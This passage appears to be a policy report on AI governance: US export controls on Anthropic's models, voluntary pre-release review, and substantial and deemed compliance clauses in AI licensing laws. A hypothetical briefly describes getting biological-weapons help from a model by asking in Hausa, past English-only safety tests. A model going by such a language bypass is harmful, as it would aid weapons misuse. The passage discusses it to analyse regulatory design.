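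The terms also differ from a typical settlement, in which a regulator and a company sign a document to resolve an alleged breach. Anthropic had obeyed the order, so there was no breach to settle. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* fairly describes the terms as "the price of getting back online", but legally they look most like promises.

The wording would need a lot of work before anyone could enforce it. None of the three terms, as quoted, sets a deadline or specifies the evidence Anthropic must produce. Anthropic also promises to notify officials of "significant" jailbreaks or patterns of misuse, whereas Lutnick wrote of "any" malicious activity. A model with hundreds of millions of users presumably receives requests for help with fraud every day. Anthropic would have to report all of them under Lutnick's wording but hardly any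 under its own.

Anthropic's list is longer in other respects. The company offers government testers early access to new models and their safeguards, help from its staff, and computing power for joint research. It also promises to work towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

If Anthropic broke its commitments, Commerce's main sanction would be to reimpose the licence requirement. That would be a severe response to a late report, and the legal grounds might not be met. To use the military-intelligence power, Commerce must find an unacceptable risk that the product will reach the wrong users. Hiding an attack by Chinese state hackers would support that finding, but refusing to discuss standards for next year's model would do little to support it. Lutnick could also act if "circumstances change", so he hardly needed a breach, and the commitments are useful to Anthropic mainly as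 a guide to what might provoke him.

However, the promise to cooperate on releases extends to models that Anthropic had not yet built. A licence might not have given Commerce that, because the June order covered only two named models.

### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary review

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on the same day as the partial release of Mythos 5. At the government's request, it delayed the full public launch and gave access only to a small group of partners, CNA reports, although no licence requirement is known to have applied. Semafor describes the partners as government-approved, which would mean that officials could reject a customer. OpenAI said only that the partners' participation had been "shared with the government", in a statement quoted by Mayer Brown. It called the arrangement a short-term step.

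An executive order of 2 June had already told federal agencies to create a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access (S&P Global, 2026). Axios reports that agencies had until August to set up a formal process for assessing cyber capabilities. The White House disclaimed any mandatory licensing, according to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*.

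| | Anthropic, 12–30 June | Anthropic after 30 June | OpenAI at the launch of GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason to hold back | Export licence requirement | Promises to Commerce | Government request |
| Who chose the users | Commerce, from 26 June, for Mythos 5 only | Anthropic, coordinating with officials over Mythos 5 | OpenAI, which shared its list with officials |
| Risk in not complying | Criminal and civil penalties | A new licence requirement | No stated penalty |

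At a House hearing in July, Representative Ami Bera asked Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, whether the government could make the next laboratory come forward. Kessler answered that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer that declines the voluntary review therefore has to consider that it might receive a letter like the one sent to Anthropic.

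The review gives developers little protection in return. Unlike a standstill, it does not end in deemed approval, so a developer can hand over its model for 30 days and still not know whether officials will object. Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government before releasing it, but lost it three days after launch.

### The government's case

The best argument for the licence requirement is that Commerce had no other power that could take effect within an evening. The executive order was voluntary, and Congress had not passed emergency powers like those in the FRONTIER Act. If a bypass does turn a public chatbot into a tool for cyberattacks, a hearing a month later would be too late. Sacks describes the export control as a last resort after Anthropic "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

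The order was also short, lasting 18 days, whereas the 2024 Senate bill would have allowed 90 days for a single review. A Commerce spokesman cited the department's speed in its defence, and the company produced a fix.

It is unclear how much danger the fix removed. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that all of them could produce the same exploit as Fable 5. If so, switching off Fable 5 deprived attackers of almost nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal to gain from the result.

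Kessler told the House hearing that Commerce had acted on its own evaluation of the risks, and said that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation makes such assessments. But Anthropic reports that researchers from the centre tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified a worldwide order. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* says it is unclear which changes persuaded officials to withdraw the order. The quick reversal could mean that the pressure worked or that the danger was never large.

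The shutdown also harmed security, because defenders use these models to find flaws before attackers do. More than 125 security specialists, including the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, signed an open letter opposing the shutdown.

### Standards, hearings and customers

On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). Two of the members, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, sponsor the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act respectively. The members asked what evidence Commerce had used, whether other models had the same abilities, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first, and what would lead the department to lift the requirement. Any developer would need the answers to judge whether its own model might face a similar requirement.

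They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that, on their reading, the 2018 Act requires for emerging technologies. Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review, and said that an "is informed" letter did not need one. But Lutnick had also relied on the emerging-technology power, and Kessler's answer about the letter does not obviously settle what that power requires.

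The lack of a standard makes it hard to rule out that officials issued the order to punish Anthropic. In March the Defense Department had declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. This evidence does not prove that the order was punitive, but a published test, applied to every developer, would have given officials a much better defence against the charge.

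Customers also had no say in their access. Lutnick's annex listed the organisations that could use Mythos 5 to defend themselves, and he could remove any of them without giving a reason. A bank left off the list had no obvious way to apply. Sam Altman said of the government's vetting, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." Semafor reports that European officials and other allies were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington, and Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the US approach volatile.

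Anthropic has since proposed part of a standard, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's technique would score low on added capability if, as Anthropic says, weaker models could do the same. It might score high on ease of use, since it essentially involved asking the model to read a codebase and fix the flaws. The proposal does not yet set the total score at which a government should step in, and the companies drafting it would be among those a government might have to stop.

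## Substantial compliance

Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its promises, but he did not say whether a small lapse would count. Under a rule of substantial compliance, a developer is compliant if it has met the purpose of a condition, even if it missed some of the detail.

### The courts' test

US courts developed the doctrine case by case. Its usual wording comes from the California Supreme Court's *Stasher v. Harger-Haldeman* (1962). Rela Stasher and her husband bought a Chrysler on instalments. State law listed what the contract had to contain and let a buyer recover her payments if the contract did not substantially conform. The Stashers' contract mentioned 36 instalments in one place and listed 39 in another. After they had driven the car about 63,000 miles, she sued to get all the money back.

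The court refused, because the figure of 36 was a typing error and the couple knew what they were paying. It defined substantial compliance as actual compliance "in respect to the substance essential to every reasonable objective of the statute".

The word "every" matters because a dealer who hides the finance charge cannot make up for it by getting the other items right. The court distinguished earlier cases in which dealers had omitted or misstated that charge, which buyers find much harder to work out themselves.

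Courts allow no leeway on requirements they call mandatory. In *The Chemical Toxin Working Group, Inc. v. The Kroger Company*, decided in April 2026, the California Court of Appeal explained that a requirement is mandatory if it is essential to the law's overall design. A campaign group had given notice that it would sue several companies over cadmium and lead in mussels. The rules required contact details for a responsible person within the group, but the notice gave its lawyers' details instead. The court accepted the notice because the companies could still learn what the group alleged and whom to contact.

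The court also cited a presumption that the legislature accepts substantial compliance, even if the statute never mentions substantial compliance. In California, at least, a drafter who wants exact compliance has to say so very clearly, and the word "shall" may not be enough.

### The nursing-home grid

US nursing homes that take patients on the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid work under a graded version. The federal rules, which the government publishes online in eCFR's *Survey and Certification of Long-Term Care Facilities*, say that a home is in substantial compliance if its deficiencies pose no greater risk to residents than "the potential for causing minimal harm". Inspectors give each deficiency a letter:

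| Severity | Isolated | Pattern | Widespread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has caused, or is likely to cause, serious injury or death | J | K | L |
| Actual harm, less serious than that | G | H | I |
| No actual harm, but potential for more than minimal harm | D | E | F |
| Potential for minimal harm only | A | B | C |

A nursing home with no deficiency worse than level C is in substantial compliance, and the government cannot fine it. A home whose only deficiency is an isolated one at level A does not have to submit a plan of correction, according to the enforcement rules in the eCFR.

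*Jamestown Nursing and Rehab, LLC* (2025), a decision from the US health department's Departmental Appeals Board, shows the grid in use. In September 2020 an inspector at an Arkansas nursing home saw one aide enter an isolation room without a gown and another carry used bed linen against her chest. The government rated the lapses D and fined the home $5,000. The judge agreed that both lapses broke the home's infection-control policy, but overturned the fine because neither could have done more than minimal harm. The aide without a gown wore a mask, a face shield and gloves, and the resident was on day 13 of a 14-day quarantine with no symptoms. The aide with the linen did not care for any residents afterwards.

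Part of the judge's reasoning would be dangerous if applied to AI. The judge accepted an expert's opinion that relied partly on the resident's negative Covid tests on days 28 and 35, two and three weeks after the inspector's visit. Nobody could have known those results when the aide opened the door. A developer that skipped a safety test could make the same argument if its model later proved harmless. A regulator should judge the lapse on what the developer could have known at the time.

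In HHS's *Resorts at Chester River Manor Corp* (2025), by contrast, each of the home's violations risked more than minimal harm. The penalty was $1,300 a day for 58 days, or $75,400.

### Good faith, best efforts and other neighbours

Under a rule of full compliance, a developer that runs a monthly test one day late is in breach, whatever the reason. Several other standards are less strict, and drafters sometimes confuse them with substantial compliance.

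Substantial compliance doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind, so a developer can fail the test despite being honest or pass it despite being careless. In a case about an accident claim against San Diego, the California Supreme Court endorsed the view that the only issue is whether what a person did served the statute's purpose, even if she was not trying to comply. Good faith, by contrast, is about honesty. The FRONTIER Act bars developers from knowingly making false statements in their reports on models, with an exception for a statement made in good faith that was "reasonable under the circumstances".

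Best efforts refers to how hard the developer tried. If a company spends heavily on a filter that doesn't work, it may have used its best efforts, but it has not achieved the purpose of a condition requiring the filter to block dangerous answers.

Substantial compliance most closely resembles a materiality threshold, which ignores breaches too small to matter, and the two often lead to the same result. They differ when small breaches add up. A developer might skip one question in each of 50 safety tests, and each omission might be immaterial on its own. But if all 50 questions were about nerve agents, the developer would have defeated one of the purposes of testing.

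A developer given a cure period is still in breach, but has time to fix the breach before any penalty. A cure period can therefore excuse a serious breach, which substantial compliance cannot.

### Where the clause goes and who has to prove it

A drafter can put the words "substantially complies" in four places, with different results:

| Place | What happens to a developer that substantially complied | Who normally has the burden of proof |
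|---|---|---|
| The duty | It has not broken the rule | The regulator, to show that the developer fell short |
| A defence | It broke the rule but is not liable | The developer |
| The penalty | It is liable but pays less | The regulator, for facts that make the breach serious |
| The test for revocation | It may pay a fine but keeps its licence | The regulator |

The nursing-home rules make substantial compliance part of the duty but depart from the usual burden of proof. The government only has to produce enough evidence to suggest a breach, and the home must then prove that it substantially complied. The judge in the Jamestown case applied this rule but doubted that it was lawful. Federal law normally puts the burden on the party that proposes an order, and after *Loper Bright* courts may no longer accept the appeals board's reading. A licensing statute for AI should state expressly who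 carries the burden. The developer is the better choice, since most of the evidence is on its servers.

The FRONTIER Act, in the July 2026 text filed in the U.S. House of Representatives, uses the idea in two places. One is the test for revoking a verifier's licence. A verifier that departs from its plan loses the licence only if it does so "in a manner that materially impairs its ability to fulfill its responsibilities". It could use an outdated version of one minor benchmark and survive. The Under Secretary would have to make the finding of impairment, so the burden is on the government. (The general ground of non-compliance still has no such limit.)

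The other place is the yearly audit of large developers. The auditor must say whether the developer "has substantially complied" with its own risk framework, and must describe any "material deviations". But the developer's duty is simply to "comply with" the framework. An auditor could therefore report substantial compliance while the Attorney General sued over the same small departures, seeking up to $1 million per day for each one. While they rework the bill, the sponsors could fix this by using the same standard for the audit and the duty.

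California's SB 53 has no substantial compliance clause. Its penalties, up to $1 million per violation, depend on the violation's severity, so a court can impose a small penalty for a trivial breach. A developer might also rely on the presumption that California courts apply to statutes that don't address substantial compliance. That argument would probably work better for a defect in a report than for a broken safety framework, because many of the cases concern notices and forms. New York's RAISE Act, which closely follows the California law, does not appear to have such a clause either. In Illinois, the outside auditors required by SB 315 will need to decide which departures are too small to report.

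### The Texas defence and its cure period

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since January 2026, applies to AI systems in general and requires no licence to deploy one. Most of its bans on private companies concern intentional harm, such as developing a system intended to encourage suicide. Only the state's attorney general can sue under it.

The Act mentions substantial compliance in a list of defences. A defendant is not liable if it "discovers a violation of this chapter through" one of four routes:

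- feedback from someone who believes there has been a violation;
- testing, including red-teaming, in which testers attack the system to find its flaws;
- following guidelines from state agencies;
- an internal review process, if the defendant "substantially complies" with the latest generative AI profile from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, or with another recognised framework.

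Lawyers disagree about the last item. Greenberg Traurig's *TRAIGA Key Provisions of Texas New Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* lists substantial compliance with the framework as a separate defence. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* treats it as a condition of the defence for companies that discover their own violations. The second reading fits the text better, because the item makes grammatical sense only as a way of discovering a violation. A company that follows the framework perfectly but never notices its violation would have no defence under this item.

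The Act does not define "substantially complies". The profile is a voluntary guide that suggests actions for companies to consider and sets no pass mark. Two experts could read the same company's records and disagree about whether it had done enough. The company would normally have to prove its defence, although the Act also presumes that the company used reasonable care until the attorney general shows otherwise.

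More strangely, nothing in the list requires the company to stop. Under a literal reading, a company that found a violation by testing and then carried on would not be liable, though a court would probably resist that reading.

The cure period is separate and applies to every violation. The attorney general must send written notice and then wait 60 days before suing, even if the violation cannot be cured. The company avoids a lawsuit if, within that time, it cures the violation, documents how, and changes its policies to prevent another. If it does not, it owes $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation that a court considers curable and $80,000 to $200,000 for each one that is not. Continuing violations cost $2,000 to $40,000 a day.

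The defence can also protect a licence that a Texas agency has issued to a company for some other activity. The agency can suspend or revoke that licence over an AI violation only if the company has been found in violation under the Act's penalty section and the attorney general recommends further action.

### A report four days late

The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to send the regulator a quarterly summary of the risks from using their models internally. Because each day counts as a separate violation, the bill would allow a penalty of up to $4 million for a summary filed four days late.

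If the report is complete and describes nothing urgent, the developer has probably complied in substance under the courts' test. Some case law supports excusing missed notice deadlines. In *Cal-Air Conditioning, Inc. v. Auburn Union School District*, a California appeal court held that the substantial compliance doctrine applied to a rule that gave a prime contractor two days to report in writing that it had listed a subcontractor by mistake.

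The answer changes if the late document is a 72-hour incident report that reaches the regulator a week after the developer had reason to believe something had gone wrong. The deadline exists so that officials can act quickly. If the developer has lost control of a model, the delay has left officials four fewer days to issue an emergency order.

A cure period would treat both reports alike, because in each case the developer has filed the report before the regulator has finished writing its notice.

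### Nineteen tests out of twenty

A licence requires 20 evaluations before deployment. The developer runs 19 and omits the one on biological weapons. By a simple count it has met 95% of its obligations.

Now weight each test by the expected yearly harm from the danger it is meant to find. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the figure is $1 million for each of the 19 tests that the developer ran and $76 million for the biological one. The share of the risk that it tested for is

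19 / (19 + 76) = 20%.

If it had omitted one of the other tests instead, the share would have been 94/95, or about 99%. A count gives 95% in both cases.

Weighting by risk is better than counting, but it still lets a developer trade one danger against another. A company that ran only the biological test would score 80% with 19 tests missing. The courts' test does not allow this, because compliance has to achieve every objective. The California Supreme Court made a similar point in a case where a claim against a city had left out a required item entirely: "Substantial compliance cannot be predicated upon no compliance." It contrasted that claim with earlier cases in which people had met every requirement, but one of them badly.

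The developer's best argument is that the licence contains only one requirement, to run a set of evaluations, and that the developer met it with only minor defects. A drafter can prevent this argument by making each important test a separate condition.

The nursing-home grid also avoids the mistake of counting failures, because inspectors rate severity separately from how widespread a failure is. One isolated failure can be rated J, but only if serious injury has happened or is likely. A missed biology test is unlikely to lead to deaths in any given year, so it would probably get a D, the same as the missing gown. A version for AI would need another grade for failures that probably do no harm but could do an enormous amount.

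### One careless contractor

The third developer keeps copies of its model's weights at ten sites. Nine meet the licence's security standard, and the tenth, a contractor's, does not. Assume that the yearly chance of theft is 0.1% at a secure site and 10% at the contractor's, and that thefts at different sites are independent. The chance that someone steals at least one copy is

1 − (0.999⁹ × 0.9) ≈ 10.8%.

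If all ten sites were secure, the risk of theft would be about 1%. The developer has secured 90% of its sites, but its risk is about 11 times as high as that. A thief needs only one copy, so security at the other nine sites does not protect the contractor's copy.

The developer has substantially complied only if the contractor's copy was useless to a thief, for instance because it was encrypted and the contractor had no key. A cure period would let the developer avoid a penalty by moving the copy to a safe site, which is reasonable unless the copy has already been stolen, when moving it achieves nothing. The 60 days could also do harm in the case of the missing biology test, because users would have access to the untested model until the developer ran the test.

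### Is the clause worth having?

The main argument for the clause is that nobody benefits from a large fine for a typing error. If every slip is a breach, developers will have their safety staff spend time checking paperwork. The regulator will also find far more breaches than it can pursue, and having to choose among them would give an administration a pretext to punish a company it dislikes. Writing the leniency into the law makes it available to every developer.

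The argument against the clause is that it moves the standard into litigation. The Jamestown decision, in a dispute over $5,000, came almost five years after the inspection. The campaign group sent its notice about the mussels in August 2022, and in April 2026 the courts were still deciding whether the notice was valid. Judges who agree on the doctrine can also disagree on the result. In the California Supreme Court's *Costa v. Superior Court*, which concerned differences between two versions of a ballot proposal, one opinion accepted that the doctrine applied but dissented from the majority's view that the sponsors had met it. By the time a court decided such a case about a frontier model, the developer might well have retired the model.

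The threshold can also be higher in practice than in the rules, which allow a penalty against a nursing home once a deficiency has the potential for more than minimal harm. LTCCC's *Citing Nursing Home Resident Harm* (2017), a report from a group that campaigns for residents, says that a penalty was highly unlikely unless inspectors found actual harm or immediate jeopardy, so homes could repeat the same failures "with impunity". The group has an interest in stricter enforcement, but its account is plausible because actual harm is much easier to prove than potential harm. An AI regulator that waited for actual harm before imposing penalties would act only after the licence had failed to prevent that harm.

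Leaving the clause out does not avoid the litigation, since a court may read the doctrine into a silent statute. It is better to include one and limit it. A licence might say:

1. A departure from this licence is not a breach if, on the facts the developer knew or should have known at the time, it could cause no more than minimal harm and did not hinder the regulator's work.
2. The developer must prove that paragraph 1 applies.
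3. Paragraph 1 does not apply to the evaluations listed in the schedule, the security of model weights wherever anyone holds them, incident reports, or orders to suspend a model.
4. A third departure from the same term within 12 months is a breach, however minor.

This wording excuses the late quarterly summary and treats the missing biology test and the contractor's copy as breaches. It also leaves less to argue about, because in the most important cases the court only has to decide whether the developer ran the test or secured the copy. The fourth paragraph covers the repeated failures that LTCCC describes.

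If the strict terms include a 200-page security standard, a broken camera at one site is a breach with no defence. The drafter should keep the strict terms few and factual, such as encrypting every copy of the weights, and leave the rest of the standard under paragraph 1. Penalties for breaching the strict terms should start near zero and rise with the seriousness of the breach, unlike S. 2938, which sets a daily minimum.

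## Deemed compliance

Under deemed compliance, the law treats a developer that meets some other standard as having met the rule. The substitute might be a technical standard, an industry code, a certificate from an approved body or another government's law. This differs from substantial compliance, which excuses a developer that has met a rule imperfectly.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to publish a report on each new frontier model. A developer also complies if it puts the same information in its system card, the longer document that laboratories usually publish with a model. This substitute is harmless because the public learns just as much. Deeming is harder to justify when the substitute requires something different from the original rule.

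### One breach under four rules

Suppose a licence requires a developer to take reasonable measures to stop its model from helping anyone make a biological weapon, and to prove that it did so. The developer exactly follows a testing standard that the regulator has approved. But every test in the standard is in English, and a user gets useful help by asking in Hausa. The regulator argues that any competent developer would have tested other languages.

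The result depends on what the law says about developers that meet the standard:

| Effect of meeting the standard | If the evidence clearly favours the regulator | If the evidence is evenly balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusive rule | No breach | No breach |
| Affirmative defence | Breach, but no penalty | Breach, but no penalty |
| Rebuttable presumption | Breach | No breach |
| Evidence of compliance only | Breach | Breach |

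Under a conclusive rule, the evidence about Hausa is irrelevant. The regulator can change the standard for the future, but it has no case over past conduct.

An affirmative defence also protects the developer, unless it has lost the test records it needs to prove that it followed the standard. Even so, the breach stays on its record, and a regulator could take it into account when the licence comes up for renewal. (The Texas defence is of this type.)

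If meeting an approved standard creates a rebuttable presumption of compliance, the regulator has to prove that the developer's measures were inadequate. Where meeting the standard is only evidence of compliance, the developer still has to convince the court and can cite the standard as part of its case.

In US federal civil cases, a presumption normally only obliges the other side to produce some contrary evidence. Once the regulator has done that, this developer still has the burden of persuading the court and would lose an evenly balanced case. Drafters who want to shift the whole burden should say so explicitly in the statute rather than rely on the word "presumption".

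### The EU's standards and its code of practice

The EU AI Act attaches a presumption of compliance to harmonised standards and something weaker to another kind of document. The European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a model that conforms to it is presumed under Article 40 to meet the Act's obligations, but only as far as the standard covers them. A standard on cybersecurity would not help a provider (the Act's term for a developer) show that it had assessed the risk of biological misuse.

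The code of practice for general-purpose models has a weaker effect. Under Article 53(4), a provider may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance with basic duties such as documentation, until a harmonised standard is published. Article 55(2) allows the same for the extra duties on models with systemic risk. Both articles grant the presumption of conformity to providers that comply with a harmonised standard, so its absence for the code looks deliberate. The code, which independent experts completed in July 2025, states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A signatory has an accepted way to argue that it complies, but the Commission can find its measures inadequate without rebutting a presumption.

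There are good reasons for treating harmonised standards and the code differently. The Commission checks a harmonised standard before citing it, and a member state or the European Parliament can formally object to it later. Experts wrote the code in less than a year, with AI companies taking part in the consultations, and the Commission and the member states' AI Board then assessed it as adequate. Under the code, signatories also define their own risk tiers and decide which risks are acceptable, so a presumption of compliance based on it would partly assume that the company had chosen well.

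A provider that has not signed the code has the same duties under the Act. It must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. This applies to Meta, which refused to sign. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show its own means of compliance on transparency and copyright. The Commission's guidelines suggest that non-signatories compare their measures with the code and explain any gaps, which makes the code a benchmark even for companies that rejected it. The Commission has discretion over whether to enforce the Act more leniently for signatories.

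Illinois bill SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would give the same code a far stronger effect. As introduced, it would shield a developer from liability for certain disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause $1 billion in damage. To qualify, the developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, and must have published a safety protocol, followed it and reported its test results. But a developer with a broadly similar protocol would be deemed to meet these conditions if it "agrees to be bound" by the European requirements, without having to show that it had followed them. An agreement that lets a federal agency evaluate its models would also be enough, whatever the results.

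The recklessness condition is in the same subsection as the others, so on a literal reading, signing the code would protect even a reckless developer. I doubt a court would accept that reading.

### Replacing a state duty with a federal one

California's SB 53 lets developers meet its incident-reporting duty by following a designated federal standard. Under the text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, the state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The document must be intended to deal with catastrophic risk, and its standards for reporting incidents must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. A developer that declares to the office that it intends to use the document is deemed to comply with the state's incident-reporting section to the extent that it meets the federal standard.

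A developer that opts for the federal standard violates the California law if it fails to meet that standard. For example, if the designated document sets a 48-hour reporting deadline, a developer that has opted for it and reports after four days has broken California law, even though the state's own deadline is 15 days. Because the office can designate guidance, opting for it could also turn voluntary federal advice into a binding state duty.

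New York and Illinois have similar clauses, which take effect with the rest of their laws on 1 January 2027. The Illinois column follows the version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state senate passed.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designating a federal text | Optional | Optional | Required |
| State duties it can replace | The incident-reporting section | Incident reports only | The whole Act |
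| Must the federal text require independent audits? | No | No | Yes |
| Must the developer send the state a copy of its federal report? | No | Yes | No |
| If the federal text no longer qualifies | The state must revoke the designation | The state must revoke the designation | The state must issue updated guidance |

New York's requirement for copies is a clear improvement on California's approach. In California, the officials who review incidents might never see a report that a developer sent only to the federal government, and their annual summary of incidents would leave it out.

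The Illinois clause sets the strictest test for which federal regimes qualify and gives the broadest relief to developers that comply with one. A federal regime must match the state's law on incident reports, risk mitigation and audits. A developer that meets the federal regime then counts as complying with "this Act", which also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to file a disclosure statement. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) takes the clause to cover only the requirements that correspond to federal ones. That is the sensible reading, but the senate's text does not clearly limit the clause in this way. Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, stresses that developers are protected only to the extent that they comply with the federal standard. A court could use those words to hold that the whistleblower rules still apply.

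No federal frontier AI statute exists yet for a state to designate. The FRONTIER Act would probably meet California's test if Congress passed it and left these state laws standing, because its 72-hour deadline is stricter. Illinois's test would be harder to meet. Illinois law would require an annual audit of a company with $600 million in yearly revenue that had spent $900 million on AI over three years. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would not, because the company's spending is below the federal threshold. Officials would have to decide whether a regime with that gap is "substantially equivalent".

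### What SB 813 gives a developer

California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, creates a system for designating independent verification organisations. Early drafts offered developers a legal advantage for using one. Under these drafts, the state attorney general would have designated private bodies for three-year terms to certify AI models, according to BillTrack50's *CA SB813*. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes a "legal presumption" that might have protected developers of certified models in civil suits.

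The signed law contains no presumption or defence. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), in a suit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The developer in the Hausa example could still lose after showing the court its audit.

Law firms have given this clause slightly more weight. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) says the clause's exact meaning is unclear but suggests that a court may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit could also count against the developer. If an auditor warned that a safeguard was failing and the developer deployed the model anyway, an injured person's lawyers would want to show the jury the report.

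The clause also depends on the standard used and does not mention who performed the audit. A developer that pays for a designated verifier gets no more benefit from the clause than one that hires an ordinary auditor to apply the same standard, though the designation may still impress a jury or an insurer.

Lawmakers also narrowed the meaning of an audit. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill covered an assessment of a model against an "advanced safety standard". The signed law defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Such an audit could show that a company has a procedure for testing its model without showing that the model is safe.

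Using a verifier is voluntary. The law expressly does not make an audit a condition of developing or deploying AI in California, and failing to meet one of its standards does not by itself create liability. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the office of its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney. The state had until 2028 to publish the criteria for verifiers, but Mondaq reports that an executive order moved the deadline up to 1 May 2027. The order also calls for recommendations on whether verifiers should work on site at frontier laboratories and check the companies' safety frameworks.

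### Later versions, withdrawal and failure

A legal reference to an outside standard can be fixed to one edition or can float, following later editions as they appear. With a fixed reference, everyone knows what the law requires, but the reference goes out of date. A floating reference stays current, but whoever edits the standard can change the law. US federal agencies generally have to use fixed references when they incorporate a private standard into a regulation. The EU also cites particular editions of harmonised standards, so following a revised edition gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission has cited it.

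The three state clauses do not settle whether a designation covers only the federal rule as it stood when designated or also later amendments. Suppose California designates a federal rule with a 72-hour deadline, and a federal agency later relaxes the deadline to 30 days. If the designation covers only the original text, a developer that opted for the federal rule still has 72 hours. If it also covers amendments, the developer has 30 days, twice as long as California normally allows, until the state revokes the designation. The state must revoke it, but the law sets no deadline for doing so. A designation would be safer if it named an edition of the rule and lapsed automatically when the text changed.

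Someone also needs the power to withdraw recognition. In California and New York, deemed compliance ends when the state revokes its designation or the developer withdraws its declaration. The Illinois senate's text mentions only the developer's withdrawal. The agency must update its guidance if a federal law stops qualifying, but on a literal reading, a developer that had already opted in could remain protected until it chose to withdraw. A court might well avoid that result, but a short clause ending protection when the federal law stops qualifying would have prevented the dispute.

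The last choice is how to treat a developer that fails to comply with the substitute. All three states treat this as a breach of state law. They could instead fall back on the original duty, so that the developer that reported after four days would not be in breach in California. Falling back is more lenient and would make more developers willing to opt in, but it would also let a developer wait until something had gone wrong and then argue for whichever rule suited it better. The states' approach makes sense when the substitute is a binding law. Falling back would be fairer when the substitute is voluntary guidance, which officials may have written loosely because nobody could be fined under it.

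### What US hospitals show

The US has used deemed compliance for hospitals since Medicare began in the 1960s. A hospital must meet federal health and safety conditions before Medicare will pay it. Most hospitals do this through a private accreditor, such as the Joint Commission, whose inspection counts as proof that they meet the conditions. A state agency inspects hospitals that don't have an accreditor.

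The government checks the accreditors by sending state inspectors to a sample of accredited hospitals, usually within 60 days of the accreditor's visit. It then calculates a disparity rate, the share of sampled hospitals where the inspectors found a serious deficiency that the accreditor had missed. Inspectors have to judge whether the deficiency was already there when the accreditor visited.

The Government Accountability Office examined these checks in a 2004 report, *CMS Needs Additional Authority to Adequately Oversee Patient Safety in Hospitals*. Among 500 hospitals that the Joint Commission had accredited, state inspectors found serious deficiencies in 157. The Joint Commission had found none in 123 of those. The disparity rate was therefore

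123 / 500 ≈ 25%.

That sounds tolerable, but the accreditor had missed

123 / 157 ≈ 78%

of the hospitals with a serious problem. The official rate divides by every hospital in the sample, including those with nothing to find, so it could never have exceeded 31% here even if the accreditor had missed everything. An AI regulator should publish the second figure as well. In the mid-2010s, Medicare's reports to Congress put the official rate for hospitals at roughly 40%. The government began testing a different design in 2018, in which state inspectors watch the accreditor at work, so these figures say little about accreditors today.

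The title of the 2004 report refers to officials' inability to withdraw the Joint Commission's status. Congress had written that status into the Medicare statute, so officials could not remove it no matter how many problems the Joint Commission missed. Congress ended this arrangement in a 2008 law, and the Joint Commission has since had to apply for approval like its competitors.

The checks are limited as evidence because a hospital can change in 60 days and state inspectors make mistakes too. The deficiencies in the 2004 sample amounted to only about 2% of the requirements inspectors checked. Missed deficiencies may also matter less to patients than the rates suggest. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared over 4,000 hospitals and found no significant difference in death rates between those accredited privately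 and those inspected by state agencies. This is reassuring about deemed compliance, but the hospitals differed in other ways, and the study did not compare inspection with no inspection.

AI would be easier to check than hospitals in one respect, because a second tester can examine exactly the same version of a model and know that any flaw it finds was there during the first test. But a regulator can sample hundreds of hospitals and only a handful of frontier developers, so if a verifier missed problems at two out of eight companies, that could easily be chance. A regulator would learn more by retesting every model, or by planting known flaws in a test system to see how many each verifier finds.

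The hospital checks also depend on the government having its own conditions and inspectors. SB 813 does not provide for the state to repeat a verifier's work.

### When deeming is worth the risk

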